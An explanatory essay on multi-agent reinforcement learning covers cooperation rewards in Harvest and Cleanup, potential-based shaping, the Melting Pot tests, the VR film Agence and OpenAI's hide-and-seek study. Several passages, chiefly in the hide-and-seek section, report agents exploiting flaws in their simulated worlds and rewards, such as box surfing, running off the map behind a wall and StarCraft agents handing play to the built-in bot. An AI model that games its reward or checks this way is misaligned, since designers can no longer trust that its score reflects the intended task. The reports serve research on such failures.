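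The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games. Harvest is a version of the orchard in which agents fine each other instead of tagging. A successful fine takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from its target. In the example above, an envious agent could give up 1 point to eliminate a gap that was reducing its reward by 10 points per step.

The other game, Cleanup, requires work instead of restraint. Apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and stop growing once the water is dirty enough. Agents can leave the field to clean the water, but they get no direct reward for it. Each episode begins with the water too dirty for apples to grow, so there is nothing to eat until at least one agent cleans.

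Agents without the penalties did badly in both games. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents cleaned consistently and the total reward was high. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement and envy a much larger one, even when only one of the five agents was envious. The envious agent fined the others when they overpicked, and they learned to pick less.

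Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what agents learn from each penalty. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that cleaning is the quickest way to let the others catch up. A fine can discourage an agent from eating, but the agent does not learn to clean from it. In Harvest, the agents only have to stop overpicking, and a fine at the moment they overpick discourages them from doing it.

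Overpicking or neglecting the water does harm only much later, and learners are bad at connecting that harm to its cause. Inequality appears at once, so a penalty for it works as an early warning. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

Both remedies have serious weaknesses. In Harvest, fines cancelled out much of the reward from the extra apples. In Cleanup, the guilt penalty works only if nearly every agent has it, because a selfish agent can stay in the field and eat while the others clean.

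*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested inequity aversion in Harvest and found a worse outcome than the 2018 study. It trained seven agents with the same fines but a newer algorithm. The agents harvested almost nothing or fined one another, and their combined reward averaged −1,935 per episode, about as much as 38 successful fines would subtract. This shows that inequity aversion can fail under different conditions, but it does not overturn the 2018 result, because the group size, map and algorithm all differed.

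Mohamed and colleagues also found a flaw in how guilt works in Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. With a strong guilt penalty, agents did not eat at all. Results improved when each agent estimated the others' rewards from its own experience and included what they were likely to earn soon. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. This worked only when agents could see the whole map. When each saw only the area around itself, its estimates of the others' future rewards misled it and cooperation collapsed.

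### Sharing the reward

A more direct approach is to give each agent a share in what the others earn. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) varied the size of this share in *SocialJax*, a set of social-dilemma games that run on graphics processors. It trains agents at least 50 times faster than earlier software, so researchers can compare many more settings. The columns below give the weight an agent places on another agent's point relative to one of its own.

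| Game | 0 (own reward only) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

On the open Harvest map, a weight of 0.25 changed almost nothing, and the agents did best when each gave every agent's reward equal weight. The version with rooms needed less reward sharing, which fits the finding that walls make a common resource easier to protect.

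Agents in Cleanup did best at a weight of 0.5, although results there varied widely between runs. When all agents share one reward, each receives points whether or not it did anything useful, so it struggles to learn which of its actions helped and may let others do the work. Keeping part of the reward personal reduces both problems.

These totals don't show how the apples were divided. Mohamed and colleagues trained five Cleanup agents to value the others' average reward alongside their own, and the group collected 1,530 apples per episode. The poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Agents that shared the work evenly collected about 12 per cent fewer apples in total, so a designer who compared only totals would choose the unequal group.

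In simpler games, a designer can calculate how much sharing is enough. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of 64 agents a different set of six "genes". The agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas in which helping lowers the helper's reward by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$. Each agent's reward was adjusted by adding the other player's reward multiplied by $h$, the share of genes the two had in common. Helping then raises an agent's adjusted reward when $hb > c$, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. If $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, an agent should help those with whom it shares more than half its genes. The trained agents cooperated as the rule predicts, and without the adjustment they all defected. The calculation works because each encounter is a single choice with known payoffs, and nobody has such a formula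 for an orchard in which agents must also learn how to pick, aim and guard.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria alone

Designers often add bonuses to help agents learn faster, for example by rewarding steps towards a goal. The danger is that agents will pursue the bonus instead of the goal. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by giving every state $s$ of the world a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and paying the agent a bonus for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

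$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent receives a positive bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and a negative one when it moves back. If $\gamma$ is 1, the bonuses along any route that returns to its starting point add up to zero, so an agent cannot accumulate bonus by going in circles.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that these bonuses leave the equilibria of a game with several agents unchanged. The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over a whole run. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and the two cancel. Only the starting state is left:

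$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy an agent could follow therefore loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, and a policy that was better than another before the bonus is still better by the same margin. If no agent could gain by changing only its own policy, that remains true. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) shows that any bonus without this form may change the equilibria of some game.

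Yet the bonuses can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because they change what the agents try early on. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a game in which two agents can take a safe option worth 9 or try to choose matching actions, which brings 10 if they succeed and −10 if they fail. Without bonuses, the agents learned to match in 72 per cent of cases. With potentials that encouraged matching, they did so every time. With potentials that encouraged mismatching, they never learned to match. They did not settle on mismatching either, because it is not an equilibrium, and took the safe option instead. The agents learned to mismatch consistently only when they received a large bonus for it that was not potential-based.

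The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged also limits its use in a social dilemma. A designer could set the potential to the number of unharvested apples, so that agents lose a little reward when the stock shrinks and gain some when it recovers. This might help them find a restrained equilibrium if there is one, but if every equilibrium involves stripping the orchard, the bonus cannot create a better one. Inequity aversion and shared rewards are not potential-based, so they can change the equilibria, for better or worse.

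*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to potentials that change during training. It also makes clear that the theorem does not determine how learning proceeds over a limited time, which is what a designer most needs to know when a game has several equilibria.

### Partners the agents have never met

With all these methods, agents can overfit to the partners they trained with, as in the laser-tag game, so a group that cooperates well may fail when a stranger joins. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of games to test for this, including Harvest and Cleanup. Researchers train a group of agents in one game, then stop the training and place some of them among agents that learned separately. The score is the average reward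 of the agents under test. The first version had 21 games and more than 80 such tests.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, once with individual rewards and once with the reward shared across the group. The agents with shared rewards did worse on average when they met strangers. In a Stag Hunt game, for instance, two of the algorithms produced agents that did about as well in training with shared rewards as with individual ones, but scored much closer to random play when tested with strangers. These agents had trained only with cooperative partners, so they had not learned to deal with defectors, who exploited them.

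Cleanup was an exception. There, only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than random, presumably because the selfish ones had never learned to clean.

The main score also leaves out the strangers' earnings, which were higher on average alongside agents with shared rewards. Being exploitable lowers an agent's score but helps whoever exploits it. A designer who cares about everyone in the shared world, not just the agents under test, might judge agents with shared rewards more favourably.

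*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the collection and again argued for testing agents with strangers, because researchers may otherwise mistake agents' growing dependence on each other for progress. A public contest followed, in which 23 teams faced 51 unseen tests. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results. The winning entry used a policy written by hand for particular games. Higher-scoring entries tended to do best in tests that did not require cooperation, and some lower-scoring ones showed more reciprocity and were better at following conventions. The analysis relied on rough yes-or-no labels for what each test required and predicted some entries' scores poorly, but it casts doubt on whether a high score shows that an agent can cooperate.

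Researchers have since applied the method to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which entrants built agents for social situations they had not seen, so an agent first had to work out what cooperation meant in each one.

The newest results on changed rewards have not yet been fully tested in this way. Mohamed and colleagues tested their agents only with the partners they had trained with, so it is unclear whether five agents that share the cleaning equally would still do so if a selfish agent replaced one of them. Guo and colleagues did mix agents from different training conditions. On the open Harvest map, a single selfish agent severely reduced the rewards of cooperators trained on a common reward, because it ate the last apples in the patches they had been sparing.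 On the two-room map, it took more than one selfish agent to do this much harm, because a lone one that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

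## Agence: film characters who fight over a flower

Pietro Gagliano, a Toronto director, wanted to put agents in a film. His studio, Transitional Forms, made *Agence* with the National Film Board of Canada, the country's public film producer, and released it in September 2020 for virtual-reality headsets, computers and phones. The makers call it a dynamic film. It is a simulation that usually lasts five to ten minutes, unfolds differently each time and restarts after the credits.

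Five three-legged creatures live on a small round planet. They have to keep their weight evenly spread, or the planet turns and they fall into space. The viewer watches from outside and can pick the creatures up, move them, throw them off or plant a flower that they crave. ETV Bharat's *A VR film/game with AI characters can be different every time* (2020), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, describes how each bite makes the flower bigger, and how its weight can eventually flip the planet and tip everyone off.

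Greedy eating destroyed the food supply in the orchard, but here the flower grows as the creatures eat it, and they risk losing the balance that keeps them all alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bite earns a creature 1 point and raises the chance of the planet flipping by 2 percentage points, and that each of the five creatures would lose 20 points of future reward if it fell. The bite then lowers the eater's expected future reward by 0.4 points, less than the 1 point it gains, but lowers the group's total by 2 points.

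Each creature's weight helps balance the planet. Removing a rival leaves more of the flower for the others, just as it left more apples in the apple patch, but it can also unbalance the planet. Gagliano told the podcaster Kent Bye, in *Training AI in a Story World*, that the creatures have to cooperate to survive.

### Scripted and learned characters

The film's creatures are either scripted or learned, and the viewer chooses which kind each one will be from a menu. Scripted creatures follow rules that programmers wrote by hand, which Pablo Samuel Castro describes in *Agence* as hierarchical state machines. A scripted creature is always in some state, such as walking or fighting, and a rule determines when it switches to another. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning choose the actions of the learned creatures, which Castro advised the project on.

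The studio trained these networks before putting them in the film, running the agents millions of times through a simplified copy of the planet with the same physics and rules. To train an agent to stay on the planet, for instance, the engineers gave it a negative reward for falling off. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly and limits how far each update can change it. Technical director Dante Camarena told The Batch, in *RL Agents SOS!*, that they chose PPO because it was the quickest at learning physical skills such as balancing.

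The creatures don't learn while someone is watching the film, so one that falls off the planet in the first session is no better at balancing in the second. Viewers could influence the trained creatures' behaviour only indirectly, through the studio, which planned to study how people played and add newly trained networks about every two weeks.

Many people thought the creatures did learn while the film ran. UploadVR's *Agence Is A Fascinating VR Deep Dive Into Evolving AI* reported that they can learn as they exist, and the NFB's own education blog told teachers in *Agence* (2021) that viewers choose which creatures will learn during the simulation. Bye also expected to teach them. He played about eight times, looking for signs that he had influenced their behaviour, and found none.

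### Four training experiments

Transitional Forms published videos of four training experiments, with short notes on each. The notes describe what the agents did but mostly omit how often, so they are better evidence that a behaviour is possible than that it is typical. They also mention Q-values, the action scores used in Q-learning, so at least some of these agents probably learned by a different method from those in the finished film.

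In the first experiment, all the agents ran copies of a single network. The designers removed the rewards for surviving and balancing, and rewarded an agent only while it nurtured the flower. The agents clumped together on one part of the planet and moved in the same direction. The studio suggests this was because identical networks give similar scores to the same actions. Agents that left the group tended to die fairly quickly. When a flower appeared, the agents began attacking one another, which the studio says was very close to the drama it had hoped for.

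As in the apple patch, fighting earned no reward itself but could give an agent better access to the food. Some attacks, however, may have happened simply because the agents were close together. Gagliano told Bye that two of the film's learned creatures sometimes fought when they got too close to each other, and agents that all head for the same flower are bound to get close.

An earlier experiment, "Playing Chicken", gave the agents separate networks. The designers wanted the agents to spread out, but to the team's surprise, only one was left on the planet in most of the training samples. It had learned to run from the others, wait for them to fall and then dash to save itself. It may have had to dash because the others were no longer there to counterbalance its weight.

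In hindsight, a lone survivor is a natural result of asking agents to keep apart. If the reward was for distance from other agents, an agent alone on the planet could not be too close to any. The experiment's name suggests the game of Chicken, but the agent that ran away outlived all its rivals, whereas the creature that gives way in shove-or-yield goes hungry.

In "Dancing and afraid", the agents again shared a network. They circled the top of the planet as if dancing. When a flower appeared, they stopped, huddled together in what the studio called "fear", and slowly stepped away from the flower.

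At least part of this scene was not learned. According to the same notes, the software forces the agents to pause while a flower appears, which would explain why they stopped dancing at that moment. They may have retreated to keep the planet balanced. The flower adds weight to one side, so agents that have learned to keep the planet level would have to move.

In the last experiment, "Fight Club", the agents had separate networks and were rewarded only for eating the flower. They were much more aggressive and fought from the start of the simulation. They learned to eat the flower while it was still a seed but shied away once it had grown. The studio itself gives weight as the likely reason for this retreat, which was similar to the earlier one.

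One of the Fight Club agents threw itself off the planet every time. The team saw this as a flaw in its training method, because agents that die early have less experience to learn from. If a run lasts 1,000 steps and an agent falls after 20, it collects only 2 per cent as much experience as an agent that survives. It then improves more slowly, so it is likely to die early in the next run too. Agents that share a network can avoid this problem if the network learns from all their experience, because the survivors' experience improves them all.

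The reward function probably made this worse. Agents were rewarded only for eating, so falling off carried no penalty beyond the loss of later meals. An agent that has never eaten has received zero reward whatever it did, so it can't learn that falling is worse than staying. A penalty for falling would give it something to learn from even in a very short life.

A designer could have expected fighting in the two experiments that rewarded only the flower, but the dance and the lone survivor would have been much harder to foresee. The experiments don't show why Fight Club was the most violent, because both the reward and the number of networks changed between them.

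Getting the behaviour they wanted was even harder. Gagliano told Bye that the team had tried to base the training on human qualities and storytelling tropes, but that this became too complex. In the version shown at the Venice film festival, the learned creatures mostly balanced. They had settled into a pattern of movement, returned to it after a viewer moved them, and only occasionally ate from the flower. The creatures drawn to the flower seemed to Bye to be the scripted ones. That was one player's impression, but it fits Gagliano's comment to UploadVR that the scripted creatures "carry the story". At the premiere, then, the craving that drives the plot seems to have come largely from handwritten rules.

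### A story with three authors

Gagliano had hoped to teach an AI system how stories work, but the team would have needed a large collection of examples. Reinforcement learning was more practical because agents generate their own data in simulation. The resulting film has what its makers call three-way authorship. The director sets up the world and the outline of the story, the creatures act in it, and the viewer can interfere at any time.

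The outline is a loose three-act structure. In the first act, which is always the same, the creatures live peacefully and work together to keep the planet level. In the second, the viewer's controller buzzes and the viewer discovers how to plant a flower. The third leads to one of several prepared endings. Gagliano estimated in Loud and Clear Reviews' *Pietro Gagliano “Agence”* that each act has five to ten branches. The team matched the stages of familiar plot models, such as Joseph Campbell's hero's journey and Pixar's story spine, to events that could happen on the planet, so that in theory any session would have a story arc.

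In the basic ending, the viewer's attempt to help has gone wrong, and the film shows how many creatures died. In what the makers call the good ending, surviving creatures ascend, fly to the next planet and become a flower there. There is also a "great ending", but when Gagliano spoke to Bye, the team was not sure anyone could reach it, because they had adjusted the simulation's rules and might have made it mathematically impossible.

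An automatic camera also helps turn the simulation into a story. When it detects a moment of conflict or loss, it picks a shot and cuts to it, although viewers can turn the cuts off and watch the whole planet instead. Newer systems plan shots in more detail. *Look-Before-Move* (2026) describes a system for simulated story worlds that first turns a director's intention into a list of what the shot must show, including the characters, their actions and where they stand. The system then searches many possible viewpoints for ones that fit the list.

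Another system displays emotions. It infers from events on the planet how a creature would probably feel, then adds a sound and a symbol such as a question mark. Bye wondered whether the creatures were talking to each other, but Gagliano told him that they do not communicate.

### The double pendulum and the 45-minute viewer

Despite this structure, Gagliano could not tell viewers which actions would lead to which ending. He compared the film to a double pendulum, where one pendulum hangs from the end of another and a tiny difference in their starting positions or speeds soon produces completely different swings. The comparison was a figure of speech, since the team did not report measuring whether small differences grow this way in *Agence*. Much of the uncertainty comes from viewers, who can pick up a creature at any moment.

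The makers knew what kinds of events to expect. David Oppenheim, the film's producer, told Bye that some of the creatures don't survive because gravity only goes one way in this world. The team could also test the trained creatures before release, since their policies no longer changed. Testing took so many viewings that the team built a console to speed up the simulation.

Gagliano's mother used the film in a way that nobody had planned for. She never planted a flower. When the creatures began to fight, she picked them up, told them to behave and put them down again, and she kept doing this for about 45 minutes. She could continue because the second act depends on the viewer planting something.

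The fights she broke up began without a flower, so competition for one cannot explain all the fighting in the film. UploadVR's reporter watched creatures bump into each other, first by accident and then in anger, and wrote that a wronged creature retaliates with a body slam. A hand-written rule for hitting back would be enough to produce this in the scripted creatures.

### Emergent narrative

*Agence* belongs to the tradition of emergent narrative. James Ryan's *Curating Simulated Storyworlds* (2018) defines it as a method in which a system simulates a world and a story may arise from what the characters happen to do. Nobody writes the plot in advance. *The Sims*, a game about running a household, and *Dwarf Fortress*, a game about running a colony, are among its great successes. Its famous failures include Tale-Spin, an early story-generating program.

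Ryan argues that people enjoy such stories for much the same reason they enjoy nonfiction, which is that the events actually happened, if only inside a computer. But he also argues that designers often mistake a simulation's raw output for a story. Most of what happens in a simulated world has no story structure. Boringness is the first problem with the form that he lists, and trouble with cause and effect is another.

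Bye ran into the first of these problems in a session where he tried to prevent every fight and save every creature. The simulation kept going, but without conflict he found it boring as a story. Gagliano's mother did much the same thing and loved it. She talked to the creatures as if they were misbehaving children, so she supplied a story of her own.

Ryan's remedy is curation, which means choosing events from the simulation, building a narrative from them and presenting it to an audience. He thinks the successful games worked because players did this themselves. For example, Tim Denee turned a session of *Dwarf Fortress* into a comic. In Ryan's live performance *Bad News*, players explore a computer-generated town by talking to an actor who plays its residents, while Ryan, as the "wizard", exchanges messages with the actor behind the scenes. He has also worked on systems that would select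 events automatically.

The camera in *Agence* does this kind of curation in a limited way, and it has to do so live. Someone telling the story afterwards could begin with the small shove that led to a fatal fall two minutes later, but the camera has to select what to show before the fall happens. A storyteller can also leave out a dull session, whereas a viewer has to sit through it or interfere.

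### How much of the drama lay in the agents

The fights and falls in *Agence* were real events in the simulation and would have happened with nobody watching, but the creatures' feelings may not have been real. Gagliano noticed that two of the learned creatures depended heavily on each other. He told Bye that he liked to pretend they were in love, and he thought their fights made the story even better. The training he described did not reward affection. Two agents that have learned to balance a planet together might coordinate their movements simply because each is the other's counterweight.

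The studio also designed the creatures' bodies to encourage such readings. In the simulation, each creature is a plain capsule upright on the planet, and the springy movement of its legs has no effect on what it does. Gagliano told Loud and Clear Reviews that the team first tried more humanlike characters but found that cuter ones aroused more compassion. They also chose a body that would suit glitches and the odd movements that machine learning might produce, so viewers could mistake a flaw in a policy for personality.

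Viewers mistakenly believed that the creatures were learning, which Gagliano called an example of emergent narrative. Their mistake also shows that watching agents can be a misleading way to study them. AI researchers told the team that they enjoyed seeing trained agents in a story world instead of on a graph. A video quickly shows that one agent jumps off the planet every time, but it is a much less reliable guide to why. A viewer who sees agents back away from a flower may think of fear before weight. There is the same risk with the stories people tell about towns of language models.

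To test how much learning added to the drama, researchers could show people recordings without saying which creatures were scripted, and ask them to describe what happened. If people told equally rich stories about the scripted creatures, learning would have added little. Repeating the test without the camera cuts and emotion symbols would show how much those added. The available evidence about the premiere version suggests that most of the drama came from the framing and the viewers, but the shared-network experiment shows that learning could also produce a dramatic turn that no one had scripted.

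### Little Learning Machines

After *Agence*, the studio set out to let the audience train the agents. While making the film, its illustrators, producers and marketing staff had begun to suggest rewards and training environments. Camarena, Counter and colleagues report in *Little Learning Machines* (2023) that these ideas often led to breakthroughs the engineers had not managed alone. The studio built tools to help these staff take part, and after several years the tools became a game, also called *Little Learning Machines*. An early version went on sale in October 2023, and the full game followed in March 2024.

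Players train small robots called Animo. They build a world out of blocks and objects, then choose which events give a robot positive reward, called Love, or negative reward, called Fear. They might reward it for collecting a crystal and penalise it for standing still or setting a tree on fire. The robot learns by PPO on the player's computer. The player can watch the training, stop it and change the rewards. Once trained, the robot must complete tasks on a set of islands without the player's help.

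Camarena and colleagues report that training several robots in the same world can produce competitive behaviour, though they give no measurements. The simulation tracks which robot caused each event, so a player can reward a robot for watering a flower without also rewarding the one next to it. In early designs, the robots needed food or batteries, and their rewards were based on those needs. The studio dropped the idea because it limited the kinds of behaviour players could create. Robots in the finished game therefore have no built-in need to compete over, and players who want a fight over food have to set one up.

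The game also has scripted characters, such as dogs. They seem smarter than the Animo early on, but Camarena and colleagues say it later becomes obvious that the scripted characters cannot adapt.

The trained robots also have trouble adapting. GameLuster's *Little Learning Machines Review* describes robots that performed perfectly in practice but walked into a fence or spun on the spot when they reached an island. They had probably overfitted to their training world, much as the laser-tag agents overfitted to their partners. The game lets players vary the training world slightly at random to reduce this. Training could also be slow. One robot practised two tasks at once for almost 45 minutes, and the reviewer gave up after 17 hours of play.

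## Hide-and-seek: opponents who find uses for the world its makers missed

Players of *Little Learning Machines* have to change the rewards or the training world to teach a robot something new. When agents compete, their opponents can provide that change. To test how far this could go, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). The researchers kept the rules and rewards the same, yet the agents went through six strategies, one after another. OpenAI said it had not known that its simulated world allowed some of them.

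### The game

One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a square arena with fixed walls and rooms. Boxes and ramps are scattered around the arena, and some of the boxes are long enough to serve as walls. Agents can drag these objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The layout changes from game to game.

A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, when nobody earns points and the seekers cannot move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. At every later step, each hider gains 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite.

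If the seekers never see a hider, each hider finishes with 144 points and each seeker with −144. If a seeker spots a hider after 100 of the 144 scored steps and keeps it in view, each hider finishes with 100 − 44 = 56. The only other reward term is a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area. Agents earn nothing for touching a box, building a shelter or climbing a ramp.

The agents learned by PPO, the method used for the creatures in *Agence*, and by self-play, in which a learning system supplies its own opponents. Each agent acted on what it could see and remember. They were not strictly independent learners, however, because during training the part of the system that estimated future reward also used information about objects and agents hidden from view.

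### Six strategies

At first the agents moved at random. The seekers then learned to chase and the hiders to run, neither of which requires objects. Running stopped working once the seekers could chase well, because hiders lose points just by being seen.

After about 25 million games, the hiders started using the preparation phase to drag boxes into doorways or against walls and lock them there. Once the seekers were released, they could neither get in nor see in, so chasing no longer brought them much reward.

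After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to get into the shelters, which had protected the hiders only from seekers on the ground. They pushed a ramp up to a shelter, climbed it and jumped in.

The hiders adapted within about 10 million more games by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before shutting themselves in. The boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp, so the seekers appeared to have no way over a wall.

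Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that none of this surprised the designers much, and that they suspected the agents had nothing more to discover. The next new strategy appeared at almost 390 million games, after a gap more than twice as long as all the training that preceded the gap. The seekers had learned that they could still climb a ramp they could not move. They dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter, where they could look over the walls. The team called this box surfing.

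By 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock the boxes as well as the ramps before the seekers could move, so the seekers could no longer ride the boxes.

The hiders probably found their responses faster because they already knew how to carry and lock things, and only had to apply those skills to different objects. A seeker that surfs has to complete a long chain of actions before it sees anyone, and it gets no extra reward for the early steps.

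### Each side sets the other's problem

Baker and colleagues call this process an autocurriculum. A curriculum is a series of tasks that a teacher arranges in order of difficulty, but here the opponents set tasks for each other by competing. The behaviour that earned reward changed even though the reward function stayed the same, just as yielding became the better choice in shove-or-yield when the partner shoved more often.

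Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seeker can keep a running hider in view for 100 of the 144 steps. Chasing then earns it 100 − 44 = 56 points, and pushing a ramp around takes time away from the chase. Against a sealed shelter, chasing scores −144. If the seeker gets over the wall with a ramp by accident for the last 20 steps in one game out of ten, it scores −104 in that game, which raises its average by 4 points. Seekers therefore benefit from learning to use ramps only after hiders have learned to build.

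This only works if the losing side sometimes succeeds. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, point out that an agent can stop learning if it loses no matter what it does, because no action then looks better than any other. The changing layouts may have helped prevent this in hide-and-seek, since some arenas must have been harder to seal than others.

Competing learners can also cycle through strategies, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats the last but none is better overall. The hiders' strategies instead built on one another. For example, a team that locks every box and ramp must still be able to build a shelter.

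### Flaws in the simulated world

Box surfing is possible because agents in the simulation move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are on the ground. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on and then moves, the box moves with it, although a person standing on a crate could not drag it across a room by pulling on it.

The agents also exploited the lack of an outer boundary in early versions of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprises from AI research, describes hiders that picked up a movable wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The seekers could do nothing about it. In response, the designers enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

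OpenAI's list of surprises, which Packt Hub reproduced, describes endless running as rare and includes two tricks with ramps. Hiders pushed a ramp into a wall in a way that made the physics engine, which calculates how objects move and collide, let it pass through and out of the play area. Seekers found they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

The designers stopped the endless running but kept box surfing and counted it as the fifth stage. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing and found it exciting. Dharna and colleagues class it as an exploited weakness and say the designers had wanted strategies that a human player might try. Both descriptions are fair, because the reward function treats a sighting from the top of a moving box like any other. Whether surfing is an invention or a cheat depends on what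 the designers had in mind.

The two exploits also differed in whether the other side could counter them. The hiders could counter surfing with actions they already had, and within about 70 million games they did, so the flaw stayed in the simulation but stopped being useful. The seekers could not counter a hider that ran away behind a wall, so the designers had to step in. The designer of a competitive world can leave some flaws for the opponents to deal with, but has to look out for any that one side has no way to counter.

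Such flaws are hard to notice from the reward alone. Dharna and colleagues report that in a combat game based on StarCraft II, the rewards of a team of learning agents rose as the researchers had hoped. The agents' behaviour showed that they were leaving the area in which the learning software controlled them, and the game's built-in program, a fairly competent player, was taking over. Agents can exploit gaps in rules as well as in physics, as workers in a simulated economy learned to do with a tax system.

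In hide-and-seek, the reward is even less informative, because each team gains what the other loses. If both teams improve at the same rate, their scores can stay the same for 100 million games. OpenAI noted that ratings based on matches against earlier versions show whether agents are improving, but not whether they have learned a new skill or become better at an old one.

### Curiosity instead of opponents

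To test whether the opponents were necessary, Baker and colleagues trained other agents to explore for its own sake. They counted how often each agent had been in each situation and rewarded it for reaching ones it had rarely visited. In a common version of this method, the bonus for the $N$th visit is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the first visit to a situation earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1.

These agents' behaviour depended on how a situation was defined. In one test, only the positions of the boxes defined it, so an agent had to move boxes to earn anything. When the definition included everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, the agents had fewer meaningful interactions with the objects, probably because they could reach new situations just by walking about. In an arena of 100 squares, for example, one box can be in 100 places, but three boxes and an agent can be arranged in 100 million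 ways.

Agents can also exploit rewards for curiosity. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for seeing unfamiliar screens in the video game *Pokémon Red*. It left the first building quickly but then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images.

OpenAI concluded that competition would be a better way than curiosity to teach skills relevant to humans as simulated worlds grow. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that competition gave the agents a reason to arrange objects in a particular way, while curiosity gave them a reason only to arrange them differently. People judged which behaviour looked purposeful, and shelters are obviously useful in hide-and-seek. A contest with another aim could have produced skills that looked as strange as those of the curious agents.

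### What the agents could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues also used five new tasks to test whether the agents had learned anything general. In one, an agent had to keep track of how many objects had moved out of sight. In the others, it had to lock a box and return to where it started, lock several boxes in a set order, move boxes to marked places, or build a shelter around an object. On each task, the researchers trained agents that had played hide-and-seek, agents that had learned by curiosity, and agents that started from scratch.

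The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both of the others on three tasks, but had no advantage in counting objects or, more surprisingly, in building shelters. According to OpenAI, the agents' skills were so tied to the game in which they had learned them that a little extra training was not enough to apply them to a new purpose.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to enable them to solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer results suggest that the agents were fitted to a niche, since an agent that had built shelters in millions of games could not readily build one when rewarded for something other than hiding.

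### Was the progress open-ended?

OpenAI suggested that agents adapting to one another might one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behaviour. However, the designers had supplied every box, ramp and lock in the hide-and-seek world. The agents could find new uses for these objects but could not make new kinds, and each stage left one fewer strategy to find. Baker and colleagues accept that this world allows only a limited number of strategies and that the agents would probably not go beyond the six they had found.

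A smaller version of the game supports the objection. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes an arena with a single room in one corner, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The agents there go through four stages of learning instead of six. Once the hiders have blocked the door with the box and taken control of the ramp, the seeker has nothing left to surf on.

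Baker and colleagues also tried three versions with food, which made the game more like the apple patch and the orchard. In one, the change in reward led the hiders to use the same boxes to trap the seekers instead of shutting themselves in. This presumably left the hiders free to collect food in the open.

The objects limited how many stages the agents could reach, but a designer who knew only the rules and the objects could not have predicted where the sequence would stop, because that also depended on the training conditions. The researchers varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience that goes into each update of the policy. Agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never learned to lock the ramps away in the games allowed, while those trained with batches of 32,000 or more learned it in roughly the same number of games. The agents also went through fewer stages when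 the researchers reduced the random variation between games.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, had much less computing power than OpenAI, and their agents got only as far as chasing and building shelters. The hiders learned to build shelters by training on four levels of increasing difficulty, with a reward for each door or window they blocked. Without the levels, they only learned to run away. Ramps were pointless because the agents could fly. Kamal and colleagues say their hiders learned to build in 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's figure counts whole games, which add up to about 6 billion steps. The experiment differs too much from the original to count as a failed replication, and rewarding hiders for blocking doors makes shelter-building much closer to a scripted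 behaviour.

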